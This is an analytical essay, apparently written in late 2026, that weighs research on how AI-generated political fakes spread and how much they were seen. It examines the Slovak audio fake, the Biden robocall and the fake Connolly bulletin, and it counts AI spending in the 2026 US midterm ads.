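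Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, had far better data on the election itself. They used a tool Garimella had developed with Chauchard, which strips out personal details before researchers see the data. Between April and September 2024, 3,127 people in 100 places across Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, donated 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups. WhatsApp had tagged 55,936 of these as forwarded many times. The researchers sorted messages by topic and asked people to label misleading claims and hate speech, but their categories don't separate AI-made items from cheap fakes. They found AI models unreliable at spotting misinformation, so a count of AI items would again need human coders. Coding a random 2,000 of the viral messages would be enough to show whether the AI-made share had grown since 2023.

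The other evidence from that campaign points to cheapfakes. Pamposh Raina, who ran a unit that analysed suspected deepfakes, said most of the material people sent to its WhatsApp helpline had been manipulated by simple methods, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. In the same article, Garimella said fact-checkers had already dealt with 40% of the viral content people were forwarding. This fits the sceptics' view that false stories were never in short supply.

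### Do AI falsehoods spread further than other falsehoods?

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers the 82,076 posts on X, on any subject, that received a helpful Community Note between January 2023 and January 2025. Community Notes are corrections that X's users write and rate, and X shows one under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A language model read the notes and classified 6,024 of the posts (7.33%) as involving AI.

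The AI falsehoods got 40% more views and 17% more reposts than the others, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. After the team adjusted for topic, tone, type of media, follower count and several other features, the advantage was 12% for views and 16% for reposts. The gain in reposts is small and would raise R in the branching model only from 0.90 to about 0.91.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, reached a similar result with about 150,000 posts up to January 2026, all with pictures or video labelled misleading in Community Notes. They counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all image posts, and the figure for AI videos was 1.25. Both studies used Community Notes from overlapping periods, so the second only partly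 confirms the first. AI's role should not be exaggerated, because real material with a false caption was still the largest category, at 60% of the images and 76% of the videos.

These findings seem to contradict the Canadian ones, in which AI images got far fewer views than other posts, but the studies made different comparisons. The Canadian team compared AI images of every kind with everything else that people posted, including real photographs from large accounts. The Community Notes teams compared AI falsehoods only with other falsehoods that somebody had corrected, and people rarely write corrections to posts with few views. The posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' collection had more than 168 billion views in total, or about two million each. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports an average of 2,108 views and a median of 17 for 40.3 million posts about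 the 2024 US election.

An invented example with 1,000 image posts shows how both results can hold. Eighty of the posts use AI.

- Of the AI posts, 79 are jokes and decorations that get 50 views each. One is a false story that gets 112,000 views and a Community Note.
- Of the other 920 posts, ten are false stories with notes, and each gets 100,000 views. The remaining 910 are mostly genuine photographs, and together they get 22.5 million.

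AI images make up 8% of these posts but get about 0.5% of the views, much as on X in Canada. Yet the AI falsehood with a note did 12% better than the other falsehoods with notes, which is the advantage Drolsbach and colleagues measured. A researcher who looked only at the 11 posts with notes would miss the 79 that got little attention.

The way notes are written and approved may also exaggerate the advantage. An AI video gets its first note after about 11 hours and a miscaptioned one after about 9, according to Chrysidis and colleagues. If people are slower to recognise AI, a fake may need a larger audience before anyone corrects it, and less popular fakes would be missing from the data. But raters are more likely to agree on a note about an AI video, which brings more AI posts into the data. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

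AI may also be only part of the attraction. The model that labelled the posts for Drolsbach and colleagues rated 77% of the AI falsehoods as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and classed nearly twice as large a share of them as entertainment. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) examined 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US campaign and found that being a meme predicted likes and comments better than being AI-made, although AI memes got some additional engagement. People may be sharing many of these pictures because they are funny or strange, as they did with the pictures of rescued cats and ducks in Springfield.

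### What X's ranking rewards

In March 2023 X published a large part of the code that picks posts for each user, and Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking step to test how it treats unreliable sources. For each post, the software predicts how likely the user is to reply, repost or like. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

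A predicted reply counts 27 times as much as a predicted like, but enough quick reactions can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources, because people react to their posts quickly but discuss them less. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sites, and 46% on posts linking to mainstream news.

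They then simulated how far 5,000 posts would spread under other scoring rules. The most effective rule lowered a post's whole score when the software predicted few replies and quotes. Depending on the threshold, it cut unreliable sources' share of exposure by roughly 5% to 8%, without reducing the exposure of mainstream news. Of the 2,083 sets of weights tested, 74% gave unreliable sources a better position than they have now. X's new weights, published in August 2026, cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5 and made almost no difference in the simulation.

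On X, posts linking to unreliable sites got about a third as many views, on average, as posts linking to mainstream news. The title of Li and Gao's paper suggests that misinformation wins on X, but they mean that these posts do better than they would under a stricter rule. They labelled posts by the website each one linked to, which left 98% of posts without a label. Their results are therefore about sources and don't directly cover AI images.

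Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts draw more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts do. A rule that requires replies may therefore hold AI images back more than X's current rule does. Even under X's rule, a picture that people only like will score far below one that starts an argument.

### Video, and the elections of 2026

The best count of AI video comes from search results. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the first 30 results for each of 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people coded every item by hand, without seeing whether it had an AI label. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made images or footage, compared with under 5% on Instagram.

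On TikTok, the AI share of videos under the hashtags for Trump and Zelensky ranged from 6% to 28%, depending on the country and the day. The share for history was higher, at about 40% in Germany. The political share in Germany fell from 24% to 10% in ten days, so these small samples are unstable. Most of the political AI videos were satire, such as leaders drawn as toddlers, but coders also found a clip of an AI-made explosion that somebody had reposted as real footage from Iran. They couldn't classify six of the Zelensky videos. Users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos, a difference similar to the one on X.

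The team took these figures from search results rather than feeds because TikTok builds each person's feed from what they have watched, so someone who lingers on AI clips will get more of them. The team also chose subjects in which AI images had already caused controversy, so the quarter they found is probably higher than the share in TikTok as a whole.

Researchers could cover far more video with automatic detectors, but these are not accurate enough yet. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, tested published detectors on real speeches, protests and press briefings. They had set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, but the detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of this footage. At those rates, a detector would label more than a tenth of a feed as AI-made even if none of it was. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*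 (2026) tested 19 detectors of three types and found that no type worked consistently on videos from different sources.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested several image detectors on images from X and found that the detectors are getting worse as generators improve. This could hide a rise in AI images. If the Canadian classifier's hit rate fell from 78% to 50%, the true share could grow from 6.6% to about 10% while the measured share stayed at 5.9%. Anyone repeating the study at the next election with the same software will need to test it on new images first.

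A month after the US midterms, nobody seems to have published a measurement of the AI-made share of whole feeds for that or any other 2026 election. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) and other research cover candidates' own material, but candidates post only a small part of what voters see. There are two partial figures for Hungary's parliamentary election in April. NewsGuard's *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. That is only one network, and there is no total to compare it with. In a survey by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026) a few weeks before the vote, 73% said they had come across AI campaign fakes on social media.

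That 73% sounds incompatible with the tiny audiences in Canada, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose that AI images get 0.5% of the views of political posts, as they did on X in Canada, and that every user has the same chance of meeting one. The probability that somebody who sees *n* posts meets at least one is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one AI-made post reaches 73% after about 260 posts, which a keen user could scroll past in a few days. Hungarians may well have seen far more AI material than Canadians did, and some of those surveyed may have mistaken real clips for fakes, but the survey can't confirm either possibility. Nearly everyone can come across AI fakes during a campaign even when they make up a very small part of what people watch.

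## Three fakes traced from release to aftermath

Even if AI fakes get a tiny share of all views, a single one can reach a hundred thousand people just before a vote, which is close to what Oren Etzioni feared in 2023. Journalists and regulators have investigated a few such fakes closely enough to show how each one spread. They include a recording of a Slovak party leader plotting to buy votes, a phone call in Joe Biden's voice, and a news bulletin in which the favourite for the Irish presidency dropped out.

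### Slovakia, September 2023

The Slovak clip lasted 2 minutes 13 seconds and showed still photos of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. Their cloned voices talked about buying votes in Roma settlements and how to reward Tódová without anyone being able to prove a bribe. The sound was so poor that the clip had subtitles. The fake Šimečka said they could discuss child pornography there and nobody would notice. Tódová later said it was so stupid that she just laughed.

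The clip came out on Thursday 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election. A 48-hour silence period had just begun, during which Slovak media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it. The times below come from *Fake voices of Europe*, a reconstruction by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper taz.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.43 am | Russian state media report a claim by the country's foreign intelligence chief that the US is rigging the vote for Progressive Slovakia |
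| 10.04 am | Creation time recorded in the video file |
| 12.05 pm | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts the clip on Telegram |
| 3.05 pm | Peter Marček, a former MP, posts it on Facebook |
| 3.58 pm | Denník N calls it a hoax |
| 4.41 pm | Police warn of manipulated recordings about the election |
| 9.51 pm | The news agency AFP publishes a full fact-check |

The story in the clip was much the same as the Russian claim, but the interior ministry's unit for hybrid threats could not prove a connection, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Harabin had forwarded the clip from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further back. That post drew about 13,000 views. Marček's two posts drew about 50,000, and 3,236 people reshared them. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than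 100,000 views. The real audience was probably larger, because the clip also circulated by chain email and in private groups that nobody could search.

The silence period, which many accounts of the case stress, did not stop Denník N from denying the story 53 minutes after Marček's first post. AFP's fact-check took about six hours because no reliable tool for detecting AI-made audio was available and the checker had to consult specialists. Facebook then marked the clip as false but left it on Marček's profile, where it remained weeks later. Nobody has published hourly view counts, so we can't tell how many people heard the clip before the correction.

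Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won the election with 22.9% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with just under 18%. Within weeks The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that a digitally altered video had "swung a recent national election", and other outlets asked whether deepfakes had decided an election for the first time. The main evidence was that Šimečka had seemed ahead in the exit polls.

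De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject that reading and attribute the polling error partly to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so anyone the clip had swayed would already have been counted on Fico's side. A gap between an exit poll and the official count therefore points to a faulty poll. Forecasts before the vote had also put Fico ahead. On the eve of the election, Russian state television cited predictions of 18% to 25% for Smer and 15% to 20% for Progressive Slovakia, and both results fell within those ranges.

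De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's win by conditions that existed long before the clip. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and many felt a long-standing attachment to Russia. Fico could therefore have won without the fake, but these conditions don't rule out that it had an effect, since a distrustful public might also believe it. De Nadal and Jančárik make this point too, and they criticise sceptics for inferring that Slovaks saw little misinformation because people in other countries consume little of it.

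About three million Slovaks voted, so Smer's lead was about 150,000 votes. If each of the clip's 100,000 known views came from a different voter, 18% of those voters had meant to vote for Progressive Slovakia, and a tenth of that group switched to Smer, the 1,800 switches would have changed the gap by 3,600 votes. Even if all 18,000 had switched, the gap would have changed by only 36,000. The clip could have decided who came first only if its uncounted audience was enormous. A much smaller effect might still matter to a minor party close to the 5% it needs to enter parliament.

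The clip might instead have brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it did, but calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking. Mobilising all 100,000 would also not have closed the gap.

Familiarity and influential sharers seem to have helped this rumour spread the most. Smer and the far-right party Republika had campaigned on the threat of a rigged election, and in one survey 54% of voters feared fraud. Harabin and Marček then shared the clip with their existing audiences. De Nadal and Jančárik warn of the reverse of the liar's dividend, in which a politician presents a fake as genuine and claims to have believed it. Neither Harabin nor Marček seems to have faced consequences for sharing the clip. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing anything like it, and in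 January 2024 a prosecutor refused Tódová's request for an investigation.

### New Hampshire, January 2024

The Biden call is much better documented, because the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, obtained the emails behind it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer sent a script to a New Orleans street magician at 8.57 am on Saturday 20 January, three days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary. The magician generated the speech with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions by 10.13 am. Kramer's father paid $150 for the job.

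On Sunday evening a company that Kramer had hired placed 9,581 calls to people on a list of likely Democratic voters. The cloned voice used Biden's catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both the primary and the general election. Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. The number came from public election filings, and Kramer chose a local one because people would be more likely to answer.

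That choice also helped expose the calls. At about 6.17 pm a voter rang the number back, and by about 8 pm ten more calls had come in from unfamiliar numbers. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The press covered the story that day and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake, so the correction was public before the polls opened on Tuesday. Kramer's identity emerged later, after the magician went public on 23 February. Kramer admitted responsibility three days after that. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but said that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls. Kramer said the scheme was meant to force regulators to act on AI.

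On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a law that restricts calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Biden message was a recording, so the law would have covered it anyway. The ruling matters more for calls in which software generates replies during the conversation.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. Its staff verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. A human impersonator's recording with the same false number could have led to the same fine. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

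Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer faced more than two dozen criminal charges, including felony voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. The defence had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic party had not sanctioned it.

Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won with about 64% of the vote through write-ins, against about 20% for Phillips. About 120,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, more than the 88,000 that the state's chief election official had forecast. This is weak evidence that the calls failed, since the forecast may have been too low. Biden's lead of more than 50,000 votes over Phillips is better evidence. It was over five times the number of calls, so the calls could not have changed the winner. They may still have kept some people at home. A researcher with Kramer's list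 could compare turnout among the people he called with turnout among similar people he did not, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The call was barely a rumour, because people did not pass it on. Kramer paid to reach everyone who first heard it, so he needed no influencer or followers. The call relied on realism and timing, and much of the realism came from the local phone number. News coverage then reached far more people than the calls had, so most people who heard the recording probably heard it in a report that it was fake.

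### Ireland, October 2025

Catherine Connolly, the left-wing favourite in Ireland's presidential election, was taking part in the last television debate on the evening of Tuesday 21 October 2025 when a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin imitating RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it, and someone in a fake crowd cried "No, Catherine." A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president.

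In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, Aidan O'Brien, a researcher at Dublin City University, called the video far better than any other deepfake of the campaign. Its makers mixed genuine footage with generated scenes, copied RTÉ's studio and graphics correctly, and got the Irish names right. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the government on AI, checked whether other news sites were reporting the story before he noticed the name of the account that posted it.

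Estimates of the video's audience vary widely. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) gives almost 30,000 Facebook views and nearly 200 shares over almost 12 hours. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* gives more than 160,000 Facebook views. The Irish Post gives nearly 200,000 for the account's "videos" together, so some reporters may have counted one video and others several. None of these figures includes the copies on X.

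Accounts of the response also differ. The head of the Electoral Commission told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. That account and the 12 hours can both be right, because the commission alerted Meta on Tuesday evening and the page came down on Wednesday, after the Irish Independent had also contacted the company. YouTube labelled its copy as synthetic and then closed the channel, while Facebook showed no label. X left copies up and said it would label them.

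Connolly won on Friday with 63% of first-preference votes, against 29% for Humphreys, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. Turnout was 45.8%, about two points higher than in 2018. A poll published five days before the fake had put Connolly on 38% and Humphreys on 20%, with many voters undecided. Voters spoilt a record 12.9% of ballots, but a campaign urging them to do so had begun weeks earlier.

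The video's realism and timing explain why it attracted attention, but they didn't make people share it widely. By The Irish Times' count it drew about 0.7 shares per 100 views, against about 6.5 for Marček's posts of the crude Slovak clip. The comparison is rough, because the counts come from different years and Facebook may have shown the Irish video to more strangers. Still, it fits the idea that people share what confirms their suspicions. Many Slovaks already expected a rigged election, but few Irish voters can have expected the front-runner to quit three days before the vote.

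The Connolly story was also easier to disprove. She was on live television that evening, and people could check on any news site that the election was still on. Nobody could show as directly that Šimečka and Tódová had never had a private conversation, so listeners had to decide whether to believe their denials.

### Why a defeat is weak evidence

An election result alone doesn't show how people would have voted without the fake, so Šimečka's defeat doesn't prove that the Slovak clip worked, and Connolly's landslide doesn't prove that the Irish video backfired. To estimate a fake's effect, a researcher needs to know how many voters saw or heard it, how many of those believed it, and how many then voted differently or stayed at home. For all three fakes, the only available figure is an uncertain count of views or calls.

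Ireland came close to having the data needed to measure the fake's effect on opinion. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) describes a panel of 1,312 people whom the Electoral Commission and its partners surveyed three times. The second round ran from 17 to 23 October, so some people may have answered before the fake appeared and others after it. But the last debate took place on the evening the fake appeared, so any change in opinion might have come from the debate instead.

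The panel is also too small. About 3.6 million people were eligible to vote, so 160,000 views could have reached at most 4.4% of them, or about 58 members of the panel. If one in ten of those 58 had changed their minds, the survey could not have distinguished that change from ordinary shifts during a campaign.

The panel's answers on turnout are a little more useful. Non-voters most often said they had been away on the day (24%) or had not known whom to vote for (20%). Believing the election was cancelled was not among the five most common reasons, but people chose from a list that may not have included it.

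### Which fakes become famous

The Connolly video was better made than most AI fakes in its own campaign. In *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reports that it and a partner group found 43 election posts with AI-made media. The vast majority were of low quality, such as a clip of the two candidates on donkeys losing a race to a jockey in "spoil the vote" colours. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, report much the same. Of the 177 posts and accounts that their team flagged to platforms, only 26 were AI-made, and most of those were poor.

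How a falsehood is made also affects how well known it becomes. During the same campaign, a quotation falsely attributed to a High Court judge drew more than 100,000 views on X, about as many as the known total for the Slovak clip. Because it was only typed text, it will never appear on a list of election deepfakes. A fake also becomes better known if its target loses. Headlines about a deepfake that swung an election would have made no sense if Šimečka had won, and two years later RTÉ still mentioned concerns that the clips had cost him votes.

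These three cases are also biased in the other direction, as are fact-checkers' tallies. All three fakes became famous because somebody exposed them, and each time the first public denial or warning came within about a day. The cases are good evidence of how a fake can spread and how quickly people can respond when they notice it, but not of how often fakes succeed.

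## Campaigns as open users of synthetic media

The makers of the Slovak clip, the New Hampshire call and the Irish bulletin all tried to stay hidden. In the 2026 US midterms, however, candidates, parties and political groups paid to show AI-made videos under their own names. This use of synthetic media is easier to measure than most, because commercial firms log political ads as they run, with each ad's sponsor and estimated spending. Identifying which of the logged ads used AI is harder.

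### The Wesleyan counts

Three American political scientists direct the Wesleyan Media Project, which analyses election advertising with data from one of these firms, AdImpact. In 2026 the project began listing ads generated or enhanced with AI. Its staff find them by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals while coding other ads. The list covers broadcast and streaming television and the internet.

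On 28 May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published a first count of spending on AI ads, which it updated in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describe a third count, which runs to 11 October.

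The total after the vote was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item that credits a report by the journalism institute Poynter. Deck doesn't say who did the count, but puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the Wesleyan project's finding of less than $50,000 for that election. The Wesleyan project doesn't seem to have published a final count. In late November the newest entry on its list of releases, *2026 Elections* (2026), was from 30 October.

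| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative share | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 73% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90%, probably of spending | not given |

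Deck describes the 90% as a share of ads, but it is more likely the Republican share of spending, which had already reached 88%. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% of 220 ads to 90%, the list would have needed about 200 more ads in the last three weeks, all of them Republican.

Some of the growth in the table comes from better counting. When the project published its May figures, its staff had only just begun coding ads for AI use, so they relied mostly on news reports and disclaimers. The project probably also searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly than the 2026 ads, since it called its AI count "a new line of analysis" in May 2026. Still, 20 of the 33 ads on the May list had first run since the beginning of April, and missed spending in 2024 could not plausibly explain the whole $187 million gap.

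The disclosure column is even more sensitive to the method. Searching for disclaimers finds ads that have them. Once the staff began to flag ads by eye, they added many without disclaimers, and the undisclosed share rose from about half to nearly three quarters. So the rise doesn't show that campaigns became more secretive. The October figure is probably closer to the truth but may still be too low, because the list misses ads with neither a disclaimer nor obvious AI visuals. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that the staff catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad that showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but miss subtler uses.

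Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads, and Greenwood counts only 30 states that require one in some form. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the many ads that don't disclose AI. Greenwood also cites a survey by the political consultants' trade association, in which 83% said they used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. If ads with AI-drafted scripts counted, the list of AI-generated ads might include most of the year's ads.

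In another respect, $187 million is too high, because the project counts everything a sponsor spent on showing an ad, even if AI supplied only a few seconds of it. According to Rogelberg, uses of AI range from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to creating a candidate's likeness. The $187 million is a minimum for spending on ads with some visible or admitted AI, but nobody knows how much of it paid for deepfakes because none of the counts separates these uses.

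### A small part of the advertising, mostly from one party

Advertisers spent a record $12.06 billion on the 2025–26 elections, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026), which quotes CNBC. Known AI ads made up about 1.6% of that spending. The Wesleyan project uses a narrower total, which in May covered only congressional and governors' races. That total had passed $7 billion by the project's 29 October release, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and AI ads made up about 2.7% of it. Both shares are much smaller than the roughly one in ten political images on X that detectors attributed to AI in 2024 and 2025, though they measure spending rather than the number of images.

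Republicans' higher overall spending on advertising explains little of the imbalance in AI ads this cycle. They accounted for about 58% of spending in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, based on figures in the Wesleyan project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), but 88% of the cycle's spending on AI ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to such ads because their leaders back the AI industry. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans find the ads cheaper and easier to make, and that the White House sets the tone for the party with a stream of AI posts promoting Trump and attacking critics.

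The method may also add to the imbalance. Republican ads have often put opponents next to Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Staff can spot a meeting that never took place, but they would find it much harder to spot AI in a Democratic ad that used it to make a street scene or a kitchen table.

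### What candidates post, print and email

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, a November 2026 paper, covers ordinary campaign material instead of ads. Three researchers at the University of Washington gathered the websites, X posts and emails they could find for 12,977 candidates for mayor, state office and Congress between 2023 and 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of 29,996 pieces of text as at least partly AI-written. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images, nearly all of them from X.

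The 6.1% figure for images is very uncertain. The team tested the model on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-made. The model missed about a third of the AI pictures (16.5% of the whole set) and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others (5.2% of the whole set). At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the candidates' pictures even if AI had made none of them. Its false-alarm rate on campaign images must therefore have been lower, but nobody knows by how much. If it raised no false alarms on those images and still missed a third of the AI ones, the true share would be about 9%. If false alarms were common, the share could be close to zero.

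The researchers combined text and images into a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a candidate's material the detectors attributed to AI. The average score rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. This rise is better evidence than the scores themselves, because a constant error rate in the detectors wouldn't produce it. However, few states elect legislators in odd years, so the 2025 candidates are not a fair sample of those who ran in 2024.

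Two team members then checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with images the model had flagged and found no AI label on any of them, from the candidate or from X. Some of the images probably weren't AI-made and needed no label, but even if only a fifth were AI-made, about a hundred AI images went unlabelled. Campaign spending records are little help in tracking the use of synthetic media, since only four of the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools had paid for one that can make graphics or synthetic voices.

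Republicans' scores for AI use in website text were only about 5% higher than Democrats' in relative terms, while incumbents' scores were 20% lower than challengers'. The small party gap seems at odds with Republicans' 88% share of AI ad spending, but the two figures cover different years and different uses. Polishing website text with AI is weak evidence of a campaign's willingness to fabricate an opponent's words on television.

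Twenty-six states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI material in elections or require its makers to disclose it. The team compared candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices, it found no association between the laws and how much AI candidates used. Candidates for federal office used modestly less under a law, but the team found no such difference for state or municipal offices, and it warns that none of this is evidence of cause. The overall result is unsurprising, because most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content in the last 30 to 120 days of a campaign, not ordinary uses such as writing a biography with a chatbot. The paper therefore shows little about whether the laws reduced deception, which was the legislators' aim.

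### Why creators let the AI show

Most of the American ads carry no disclaimer, but that doesn't mean that their makers wanted to fool anyone. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, separate the two questions. They interviewed 72 people, 35 of them in Taiwan around its election of January 2024 and 37 in India just after the 2024 vote. In both places they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and others who respond to propaganda, and in India also to consultants, influencers and advertisers who make political content. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious, through a label or simply a cartoonish look, and by whether the portrayal flatters or attacks:

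| | AI is obvious | AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes": the prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious imagery | "Auth fakes": a speech that the candidate had dubbed into other languages |
| Attacking | "Deep roasts": opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fakes": a speech altered to add controversial remarks |

The interviewees had expected mostly the last kind but saw relatively few. Indian creators gave several reasons for leaving the AI visible. They feared defamation charges, a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna had caused a national outcry, and Modi had said deepfakes should be banned. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, began putting a visible watermark on his work. Creators also worried about their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, whose marketing business grew out of a popular Instagram page, said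 clients would drop him if they found out he was doing something shady.

They also thought that obvious fakes worked. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made a picture of a candidate more cartoonish, and said that people who follow the message "do not care whether the image is real". If he is right, the improvement in realism since 2022 matters much less for this kind of propaganda than for a fabricated confession.

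These interviews call for some caution. The researchers found people through introductions and paid the Indian participants between $100 and $400. Someone who makes deceptive fakes for a living is unlikely to accept such an invitation, or to admit it on a recording. Daepp and colleagues also stress that legal and reputational risks restrain only people who have a reputation to protect. Anonymous troll accounts and foreign operators have much less to lose.

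### The ads against James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was the target of several of the best-known AI ads of 2026. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which a fake Talarico read out old social media posts. The posts were genuine, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), but Talarico had never recorded himself reading them.

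In June the conservative non-profit Citizens for Sanity released an AI ad that put Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and had him sing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that the ad had millions of views online. The group paid a six-figure sum for the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Later an ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico answered that he had tried to ban such deepfakes by law and that "they are lying about a candidate in this race", as Rogelberg reports.

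All three are deepfakes, but some could mislead viewers much more than others. Viewers fooled by the first would wrongly believe the recording was real, but Talarico did write the posts, though the choice of posts and the tone of the reading could still distort his views. Hardly anyone can have believed that he put on the dress. The Paxton ad comes closest to the fabrications that people feared in 2023, because viewers can't tell from the ad whether Talarico ever said anything like the monologue.

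This style of attack was already common in the primaries, and both parties used it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a January video from Paxton in which John Cornyn, the Republican senator he later defeated, danced with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. Paxton's post said that Cornyn had called her his "dance partner", a figure of speech that the video depicted literally. Crockett's campaign also used AI, according to Axios.

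Greenwood reports a poll by the foundation of the consultants' association in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway. Perhaps their consultants think voters forgive their own side, or that voters who object to the method still remember the message, but the poll can't confirm either explanation. In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether the ads would bring out voters.

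### Do the ads feed rumours?

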